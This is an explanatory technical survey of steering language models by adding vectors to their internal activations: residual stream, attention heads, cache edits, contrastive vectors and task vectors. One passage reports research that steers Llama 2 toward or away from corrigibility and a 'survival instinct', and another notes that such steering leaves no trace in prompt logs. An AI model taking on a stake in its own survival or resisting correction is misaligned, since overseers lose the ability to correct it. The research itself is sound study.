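# In-context vectors and other ways of steering language models without written instructions

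## Where a vector can enter a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. People usually change a model's behavior by writing it an instruction (prompting) or by training it further so that its parameters change (fine-tuning). Steering, a less familiar option, adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers the model computes as it runs. This shifts the output toward some topic, tone, task or attitude without a written instruction. The vector may come from subtracting the model's internal state on one text from its state on another, from a handful of worked examples, or from training. Most of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, making it possible to inspect and alter their internal state.

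### One prompt, step by step

This section's example is the prompt "The soup at this restaurant was", processed by gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dimensions. It is no longer a leading model, but it is a fairly ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. Common words usually get one token each, so this prompt becomes six tokens, each represented by a whole number. The model looks up each token in a table that holds a vector of 2,880 numbers, called an embedding, for every vocabulary entry. After this step, the model works only with these six vectors.

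Each vector then goes through 36 layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, which *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the vector before layer $l$ and $F_l$ is the layer's computation. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, every layer takes its input from it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Much of steering rests on this. If someone adds an extra vector after layer 15, layers 16 to 36 process it just as they would process a contribution from an earlier layer. (There is a limit. Before each block takes its input, gpt-oss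 rescales the stream to a standard size, so a very large added vector shrinks everything else.)

A layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so in several parallel units, the attention heads. A head multiplies each token's activation by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "was" with the keys of all six tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

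$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V$$

with $D_h$ the length of a query, 64 in gpt-oss. If "soup" gets most of the weight, the head adds mostly a transformed copy of the value of "soup" to the stream at "was". Each gpt-oss layer has 64 query heads. Engineers describe their outputs as one stacked block, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as letting each head add its own separate contribution to the stream, which is why it makes sense to intervene on a single head.

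After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation of "was" by a second table, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, perhaps "cold", appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

At this last step the effect of an added vector is simple enough to write down. Let $h$ be the final activation and $e_y$ the unembedding vector of token $y$. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, reproduce a short derivation by Raina and colleagues which, for our soup, comes to

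$$\log p(\text{excellent}) - \log p(\text{cold}) = \langle h,\; e_{\text{excellent}} - e_{\text{cold}} \rangle$$

Adding a vector $s$ to $h$ changes the gap by $\langle s,\; e_{\text{excellent}} - e_{\text{cold}} \rangle$, whatever the prompt. There is no such formula for a vector added earlier, because the remaining layers transform it in ways that depend on the rest of the text.

To choose the word after "cold", the model needs the keys and values of the first six tokens again. They have not changed, since a token's computation depends only on itself and the tokens before it, so the software keeps them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. In gpt-oss, each group of eight query heads shares one key and one value. For each token, a layer therefore stores eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each, which makes 1,024 numbers per layer and 36,864 across the whole model. (Half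 the layers look back only 128 tokens and can drop older entries.) A run has two phases: prefill, in which the model processes the prompt and fills the cache, and decoding, in which it produces one token at a time. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) points out that future predictions depend on the past only through the cache. The cache therefore holds everything the model retains of the prompt, and editing it can steer what the model writes next.

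### Four places for a vector

| Place | What the software does there | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Puts extra vectors among the word embeddings | Soft prompts (trained vectors that match no word) |
| Residual stream of a layer | Adds a vector to a token's activation, or overwrites the activation | Steering vectors from contrasting texts; in-context vectors, task vectors and function vectors, all from worked examples |
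| Output of an attention head | Adds a vector to what selected heads contribute | Inference-time intervention |
| Key-value cache | Changes the stored keys and values, or supplies extra ones | Cache steering; prefix-tuning |

The layers can process input vectors that don't come from the lookup table. Models that accept images depend on this. According to DeepSeek (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a separate network to convert a picture into vectors of the right length, then processes them in sequence with the embeddings of the surrounding words. A soft prompt enters the model the same way, but its vectors are trained to make the model do a task well instead of encoding a picture.

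The residual stream is the most common site, according to the survey of methods in *MetaSteer*. Steering there changes the activation $h$ to $h^* = h + c\,s$, where $s$ is the steering vector and $c$ is the steering strength. Everything in the model passes through the stream, so a vector added there can affect almost anything. Jafari and colleagues also consider this the drawback, because the change affects computations it wasn't meant to.

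The choice of layer makes a large difference. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) tested this on a 12-layer GPT-2 with frozen weights. For each sentence in a set, it searched for one vector that would make the model produce exactly that sentence, then scored the output with BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. Vectors in layers 6 and 7 scored 100 when added at every token and above 99 when added only at the first. Vectors added at the embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output table scored 6.7. The paper suggests that too little of the model remains after that point. The formula for the log-probability gap supports this explanation, because a fixed vector at the end gives the same words the same boost at every step and so cannot produce the successive words of a sentence.

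Vectors can also be added at individual attention heads, which are a narrower target. Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues, 2023), as described in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), uses small classifiers to find heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then adds vectors at those heads. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) similarly steers 22 heads in layers 28 to 36 of a Qwen model, with a separate direction for each head. Its controls, which are worth copying, use random vectors of the same length and the real vectors shuffled among the heads to check that the result does not come from disturbance alone. It is less clear whether heads are a better place to intervene than the alternatives. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*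 (2026) compared a point inside attention, just before its output projection, with the output of the feed-forward network. Vectors could be stronger at the attention site before the text became incoherent, while the feed-forward site did well on correctness at moderate strength. The comparison used one small Gemma model writing software tests, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Edits to the cache differ in their timing. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process the prompt as usual and then, once, add vectors to the stored key and value of one token at every layer:

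$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k, \qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

A vector added to the residual stream passes through every later layer, and its effects can accumulate when the software repeats the addition at each new token. Cached entries pass through no further layers, so Belitsky and colleagues can edit the cache at every layer at once without this accumulation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) rescales cached values instead of adding to them. Because attention's output is a weighted sum of values, multiplying one token's value has much the same effect as changing how much attention that token receives.

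A vector added at one of the four places can affect another. For example, adding a vector to the stream of a prompt token at layer 10 changes the keys and values that later layers compute for that token, which are then stored in the cache. Soft prompts influence later words only through their keys and values.

Some recent models also complicate the map. DeepSeek (2026), in its report on the V4 models, replaces the single residual stream with several parallel copies, which each layer mixes, reduces to one vector for its computation and expands again:

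$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $X_l$ holds all the copies, so anyone adding a vector must choose which copy to add it to. The same models compress the cache along the length of the text, so a token outside a short recent window no longer has its own entry to edit. In V4.1-Flash, groups of layers share cached entries, and most prompt tokens skip most of the computation in the upper half of the network. A method that adds a vector to the prompt at layer 30 would therefore have little to modify.

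### Prompting, training and steering

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches to ways of changing a path through a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path partway along. In practice, prompting requires only a text box. Fine-tuning requires data and training hardware, and it produces a changed model. Steering requires access to the running model's activations, but the model returns to its original behavior when the software stops adding the vector.

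Steering is "non-linguistic" only in how people apply it. Turner and colleagues get a vector by subtracting activations on the word "Hate" from activations on the word "Love". Belitsky and colleagues compute theirs from full worked solutions written by another model, GPT-4o. The text is used beforehand to compute the vector, and the model receives only numbers at run time, so a person reading a log of the prompts would find no trace of the intervention.

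Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. Ostermann and colleagues classify soft prompts as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because gradient training produces them, while Turner and colleagues list them as interventions on embeddings. *MetaSteer* describes its method as steering, but the method adds small trained corrections to the attention matrices, which are weights. The paper's reason for changing weights is that a weight change can have a different effect in each context, whereas a fixed vector pushes in the same direction every time.

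Several of the methods in the table try to replace prompts that contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task. Learning a task from demonstrations, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Given "cold → hot, tall → short, early →", a capable model will continue with "late" without being told that the task is to give opposites. Elhage and colleagues traced a simple form of this ability in small attention-only models to what they named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. These heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers. It is unclear how far they account for the opposites example in a large model, and Ostermann and colleagues still describe the mechanism behind in-context learning as an open research question.

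Demonstrations take up space in the context, and results vary with their wording and order. They affect the answer only through their keys and values, which attention converts into vectors that it adds to the residual stream at the final token. If these vectors are roughly the same from one question to the next, someone could compute them once and leave the demonstrations out. In-context vectors rely on this assumption, which has to be tested by experiment.

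### Concepts as directions

There is no obvious reason why adding one fixed vector should make a model kinder or more truthful and not merely confused. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving an activation along a direction strengthens the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the popularity of the idea to word embeddings from 2013, in which

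$$\text{emb}(\text{king}) - \text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{man}) - \text{emb}(\text{woman})$$

Even there, the pattern was inconsistent. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every feature a model uses, is false. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single vector means "one day later". The weak form covers only some features and has plenty of support. Researchers have found usable directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge. But Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the hypothesis doesn't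 cover.

The result can depend on how one defines the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white piece 62 to 75% of the time, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead. Frequency in the training data seems to matter too. Two models represented the relation between countries and capitals linearly but not the one between companies and their chief executives, and the difference tracked how often the paired names occurred together. Even when a classifier can extract a concept from an activation, the model may not use that concept. Testing whether it does requires changing the activation and observing the output.

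So Lee and colleagues want every such claim tied to a named model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Ostermann and colleagues reply, in effect, that steering does not need the hypothesis to hold everywhere, only enough approximate linearity at the point of intervention. That seems right, but it also means the hypothesis cannot guarantee that any particular vector will work. The main theorems in its favor concern the final layer, while experiments mostly find steering strongest in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch. In one study of behaviors including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, steering was strongest at the 15th of 28 layers.

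### Early work

The first methods found their vectors by search. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues paired GPT-2 with either a tiny classifier for some attribute, such as positive sentiment, or a list of topic words. At every generated token they computed which change to the cached keys and values would make the attribute more likely and took three to ten small steps in that direction, with a second term to keep the output fluent by holding it close to the unmodified model's. This gave control over topic and sentiment without retraining, but it required repeated forward and backward passes for each token. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues ran the search before generation instead, finding one vector per sentence. They also found that the vectors supported arithmetic. They subtracted the average vector of 100 negative restaurant reviews from that of 100 positive ones, and adding 1.5 times the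 difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" produced "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the same multiple from the vector for a favorable review produced a loop about bitter taste, an early example of how steering too strongly can degrade the text. Each sentence still needed its own run of gradient descent. In 2023 Turner and colleagues eliminated the search by running the model on two short contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

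## Steering vectors computed from contrasting texts

Most researchers after Turner and colleagues average activations over many texts before subtracting, a method called difference of means. It requires one set of texts with the target behavior and another without it, but no training.

### The recipe

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used a typical version. For a trait such as joy, a language model wrote 500 responses under an instruction to display the trait. The contrasting 500 came either from an instruction to display the opposite or from an empty prompt. The researchers ran every text through the model they meant to steer, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and averaged it over the tokens to get one activation per text. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' means:

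$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Here $P$ is the set of texts with the behavior and $N$ the set without it. As before, steering adds the vector to an activation $h$, multiplied by the steering strength, here written $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two cheerful texts give the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two gloomy ones give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2). The means are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), so the steering vector is (2, −1, 0). The third number varies from text to text, but equally in both sets, so it cancels. Now suppose the model reaches the activation (3, 1, 2) while writing a reply. At strength 0.5, the result is

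$$(3, 1, 2) + 0.5 \times (2, -1, 0) = (4,\ 0.5,\ 2)$$

and the remaining layers continue from there. A strength of −0.5 would give (2, 1.5, 2), a push toward gloom.

If the texts come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. The pairs here differ by (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0). Neither equals the average, so a vector computed from one pair depends heavily on the choice of pair.

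Averaging removes only what the two sets have in common. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a difference between activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept on which the texts differ. If the cheerful texts are also shorter, the vector will include some of the direction for brevity. Better-chosen texts reduce this problem but can't eliminate it, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than $d$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

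### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner and colleagues call their method activation addition. It pads the shorter of two prompts with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. It adds the resulting short series of vectors to the activations at the first few tokens of the user's prompt. The vectors affect the reply only through attention to those tokens.

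The running example subtracts the activations for a blank from those for "weddings". Adding this vector at the most effective layer made over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contain wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Other experiments gave smaller effects. A love-minus-hate vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an older open-weight model, from 0.134 to 0.112, and that of Llama 3 8B from 0.114 to 0.108. When the task was to continue a negative film review positively, the vector raised Llama 3's success rate from 42% to 67%, but a measure of disfluency also rose, from 6.1 to 15.2.

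Whether steering worked depended on which text was subtracted. Given the prompt "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL still produced insults when steered with "Love" minus a blank, but "Love" minus "Hate" made the completion affectionate. Turner and colleagues found pairs that worked by trying many.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The yes answer counts as corrigible, meaning open to correction by people. The method reads the activation at the answer letter, the only token that differs, and averages the differences:

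$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\, c_p,\, c_n) \in D} \big[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \big]$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $p$ the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ the letters for and against the behavior. The letters also leave a trace of their own, since an activation at "A" always differs from one at "B". That trace cancels only if the behavior corresponds to each letter about equally often. In use, the method adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

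Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors on held-out questions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the survival instinct vector raised the probability of the answer showing that instinct from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. For sycophancy, both changes lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60 when the vector was added and to 0.56 when it was subtracted.

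Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always affect free text. When GPT-4 rated written answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rating for corrigibility rose from 2.82 to 4.70, but the rating for refusal stayed at 4.62. On a general-knowledge test, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Panickssery and colleagues consider this a minor change, but they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.5. The drop to 0.57 therefore removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

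Generating one of these vectors took under five minutes on a single GPU. Applying the same subtraction to demonstrations produces in-context vectors.

### Layer and position

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. The wedding vector worked best much earlier, at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2-XL, and had some effect even at the first layer. This may be because a topic is closer to the individual words of the input than a disposition such as corrigibility is, but neither experiment tests this.

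A steering vector can be added at a different layer from the one it was taken from. A vector from layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 also worked when added at other layers, and at some earlier ones it worked better than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the relevant information by then. Vectors taken too early work poorly. Turner and colleagues computed an anger-minus-calm vector from the embeddings, before any layer had processed the words, and found that adding it at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL had almost no effect. A vector from just before layer 2 made the text angrier on some runs and friendly on others.

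The effect of the layer is hard to separate from the effect of steering strength. The residual stream generally grows in length with depth, so a vector of constant length makes up a smaller part of it in deeper layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they used one multiplier for all layers, which may have skewed their choice of layer. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) instead searched over layer and strength together in Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts speech. Layers 10 to 16 worked best for both transcription and emotion recognition. Steering at deeper layers needed less strength for the same effect and broke down sooner, which the paper attributes to fewer later blocks renormalizing the stream.

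The best layer to steer may differ from input to input. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how steeply the log-probability gap between the wanted and unwanted answers rose with steering strength. The best layer for each input differed from the best fixed layer for the whole dataset by an average of 3.8 layers in a 32-layer Llama 2 and 6.5 in a 40-layer Qwen 1.5. Using each input's own best layer increased the slope by 55% and 86%, respectively. Those gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer required testing every layer on each input. A small network that predicts the layer from the prompt also beat the fixed layer, though this only partly solves the problem of vectors that fail on individual inputs.

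Methods differ just as much in which tokens they steer. Activation addition changes the start of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition changes every token after the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the vector at every prompt token. Adding it at every generated token, called full steering, is common in recent work. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) uses full steering to move models toward occupations, and notes that the first word of the reply is unsteered because the model processes the prompt without the vector.

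Panickssery and colleagues note that adding the vector at every position after the prompt limits how strongly they can steer the model before the text degrades. They suggest that steering at fewer, better-chosen tokens might give a better trade-off between steering strength and text quality. The right choice of positions also depends on where the relevant information is. In Qwen2-Audio, adding a transcription vector at the text tokens gave a word error rate of 14.9% on a standard set of recordings, and adding it at the audio tokens as well reduced the rate to 8.35%.

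### Strength

A strength of 2 in one paper may change activations far more than a strength of 10 in another, because the change also depends on the vector's length. The vector (2, −1, 0) has a length of about 2.24, so a strength of 0.5 moves an activation by 1.12. Some researchers use the raw difference, others first rescale it to length one, and Panickssery and colleagues give the vectors for their seven behaviors a common length. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* makes strengths more comparable by rescaling the vector relative to the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. It then chooses the layer and strength on held-out questions by a rule fixed in advance, and includes a random vector of the same length as a control.

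Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what should happen as steering strength increases. In their simplified model, the probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls as the few tokens the vector favors most take over. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it, and the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. A middle range of strengths is therefore useful, because the concept is prominent but the language model still has a choice of words.

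The cost appears in the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the model predicts real text. For small strengths, its increase is

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \,\text{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. The variance runs over the possible next tokens. The formula has no term in plain $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already predicts as well as it can, so a small push in either direction makes it worse. One practical consequence is that halving a small strength cuts the damage to about a quarter.

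This concerns average performance. Prediction can still improve on the target topic, and the wedding vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by about 12% on wedding-related sentences. It also lowered perplexity by 0.6% on unrelated sentences, which is possible because no real model is perfectly trained. The derivation also assumes that each context contains words from only one concept, and it leaves out attention and normalization. Still, experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the predicted curves. The main exceptions came when punctuation became the most likely output instead of words related to the concept.

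At very high strength, the prompt no longer affects the output. In the three-number example, a strength of 100 turns (3, 1, 2) into (203, −99, 2), which points almost exactly along the vector. Because the model rescales its activations, its word probabilities approach a fixed set that depends on the vector and not on the input. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens under a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Turner and colleagues had the same problem with a wedding vector at strength 100. The model still wrote about weddings, but in broken sentences.

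Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates in this way, then searching lower strengths for the one that expresses the concept most without reducing prediction quality beyond a set limit. This method still requires a search, but a shorter one.

### Which activations to read

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that texts that visibly display a behavior are often a poor source for its steering vector, although they seem the natural choice. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers varied only the source text and the tokens from which they read activations. The targets included mentioning cats or coffee, writing with many emoji, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. They counted an output as a success if another model judged it both on target and readable.

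| Source text | Read at the last token | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source text contains an instruction to use emoji but no emoji-filled answer, and its last token is where the model is about to begin such an answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering vectors work much better when they capture what the model is about to do than when they capture what it has already written.

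Averaging over a question and its answer also works fairly well, which looks like a counterexample. Their explanation is that a model partway through an emoji-filled answer is also preparing to continue in that style, so the average includes some of the useful states. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving antonyms, where nothing remains to be done once the answer appears. Vectors read before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over a completed question and answer. They also removed the component that matched the "about to answer" direction from the answer-based vectors. Success for the instruction, question and answer source fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen, so this component accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

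Contrastive activation addition computes its vector from the activation at an answer letter, after the choice is made. This need not conflict with the finding, because Panickssery and colleagues observed that a model that has just given a letter typically goes on to justify it. The activation at the letter may therefore also reflect later behavior.

The state just before an answer also contains irrelevant information, such as the question and the chat formatting. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the state produced by a matched prompt. For example, the full prompt might ask for sentences about dogs and end partway through an answer, with "I feel less stressed with my". The matched prompt keeps the final question and those words but drops everything about dogs. With this method, which they call tail subtraction, averaged vectors succeeded 86% of the time in Gemma, compared with 60% when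 subtracting ordinary contrasting prompts and 29% when subtracting nothing. In Llama, the success rate was 55% with tail subtraction and 35% with ordinary contrasting prompts.

These scores, like those in the table, are the best over many combinations of layers and strengths, so a user who had to fix the settings in advance should expect lower scores. The ranking of sources is more reliable, because reading activations before the answer still worked better than averaging them over the answer when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about source texts, but only for a few personality traits.

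### Adding, projecting out and rotating

Addition is the most common way to apply a vector. An alternative, directional ablation, removes whatever part of the activation lies along the vector. With $d$ for the steering vector rescaled to length one, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write it as

$$h' = h - d\,(d^{\top} h)$$

It has no strength to choose, but it can only erase a concept, not strengthen or reverse it. Vu and Nguyen propose rotation, which turns the activation toward or away from a direction within a plane and keeps its length fixed. If $r$ is the activation's length, $w$ the unit vector along its part perpendicular to $d$, and $\gamma$ the cosine of the wanted angle, a rotation to that angle gives

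$$h' = r\left(\gamma\, d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; w\right)$$

The following results use the activation (3, 1, 2) and the steering vector (2, −1, 0) from before.

| Operation | Result | Length | Angle to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3.74 | 53° |
| Adding at strength 0.5 | (4, 0.5, 2) | 4.50 | 42° |
| Rotating to 42° | (3.33, 0.42, 1.66) | 3.74 | 42° |
| Projecting out | (1, 2, 2) | 3.00 | 90° |
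| Rotating to 90° | (1.25, 2.49, 2.49) | 3.74 | 90° |

Ignoring length, adding a steering vector rotates the activation partway toward that vector, and projecting the vector out rotates the activation to 90 degrees from it. Vu and Nguyen argue that length hardly matters, because current models rescale the activation before each attention and feed-forward block. But each block adds its output to the unscaled activation, so the same output from a later layer turns a longer activation less.

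Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the direction and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. This supports the case for rotation, at least for these concepts.

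Keeping the length fixed nevertheless caused problems when they steered strongly. They compared rotation with an addition whose strength varied by token so that both reached the same angle. If $c$ is the cosine of the original angle, the addition changes the length by a factor of

$$\frac{\lVert h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

For an activation that starts perpendicular to the vector, the factor is 1.05 at $\gamma = 0.3$ and 1.40 at $\gamma = 0.7$. Rotation to $\gamma = 0.7$ instead keeps the total length the same and shrinks everything unrelated to the steered concept to 71% of its size. At such high values of $\gamma$, the rotated models became much worse at predicting ordinary text and lost more general knowledge. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering effect by at most 2.5 percentage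 points. This was the largest increase tested, so the best value may be higher.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for the rest of the context. But when they applied ordinary addition at a single strength, restoring the original length afterward changed the model's behavior little, which fits this explanation poorly. How far each token turns also seems to matter. They steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, which is deeper than most of the best layers in earlier work.

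Combining steering vectors is also difficult because the length of their sum depends on the angle between them. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the directions for several tones of voice at one layer and found a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding two vectors of length one gives a combined length of 1.05 for the first pair and 1.71 for the second, so the same settings steer the model more strongly with the second pair. *ORBIT* replaces the sum with a joint rotation.

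## Task vectors and function vectors: extracting a task from examples

Demonstrations can yield a vector for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, whereas contrasting texts mostly yield vectors for a tone, a topic or an attitude. In 2023, two groups independently showed that a model already computes such a task vector while it processes demonstrations, and that the vector still works when copied into a run without any.

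### Copying one activation

Given "cold → hot, tall → short, early →", a model predicts "late" from the activation of the last arrow. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether this computation splits into two stages. The lower layers would turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$ that stands for the rule, and the upper layers would apply the rule to the query $x$, here "early":

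$$T([S, x]) = f\big(x;\ \theta(S)\big)$$

where $T$ is the output of the whole model. Nothing in a transformer guarantees this, since every layer can look back at both the demonstrations and the query. The experiment therefore cut off both routes:

1. The researchers ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and recorded the activation of the last arrow at layer $L$. This is the task vector. It cannot contain the real query, which the model has not yet processed.
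2. They ran the model on "early →" alone and overwrote the arrow's activation at layer $L$ with the task vector.
3. The remaining layers ran as usual. They could get the rule only from the task vector, and the query only by attending to "early".

Most steering adds a vector to an activation, whereas this method replaces the activation. (Some papers also use "task vector" for a difference between two models' weights, which is something else.)

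Hendel and colleagues tried 18 tasks involving letters, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, all with one-token answers. The seven models, now old, came from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers chose the layer using a separate set of questions, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer whatever the model's size. On average, the task vector preserved 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. Individual results varied a good deal, as these accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA show.

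| Task | Query alone | With task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The weakest case was English to Spanish in the smallest Pythia model, where the vector scored 0.26 and the demonstrations 0.76.

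To test whether a model would use visible demonstrations instead of the vector, the researchers showed LLaMA demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector of another. The vector mostly overrode the demonstrations. With demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for capitalizing, LLaMA capitalized the query 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

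Hendel and colleagues also multiplied task vectors by the output table to see which words scored highest. For the French-to-English vector in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the high-scoring words included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the results for other tasks included seemingly unrelated words such as "Mason" and "Lorenzo", and the high-scoring tokens in the largest Pythia model were mostly single letters and common short words.

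### Finding the attention heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with nearly the same idea. They averaged the last token's activation over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's activation on a new word with no demonstrations. When they added it at layer 12 of 28, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. A whole activation includes much besides the task, so they looked for the parts that carried the task.

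Any information the last token has about the demonstrations must have arrived through attention heads, of which GPT-J has 448. For antonyms, the search went as follows:

1. Run 100 prompts, each with ten correct antonym pairs and a query. Record what every head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average it over the prompts. Call the average for head $j$ $\bar a_j$.
2. Shuffle the answers within new prompts, giving pairs like "cold → short, tall → hot". The model can no longer infer the task reliably, and the probability of the right answer falls.
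3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Step 3 gives the causal indirect effect of head $j$. With $\tilde q$ for a shuffled prompt that ends in "early →",

$$\text{CIE}(a_j) = P\big(\text{late} \mid \tilde q,\ a_j := \bar a_j\big) - P\big(\text{late} \mid \tilde q\big)$$

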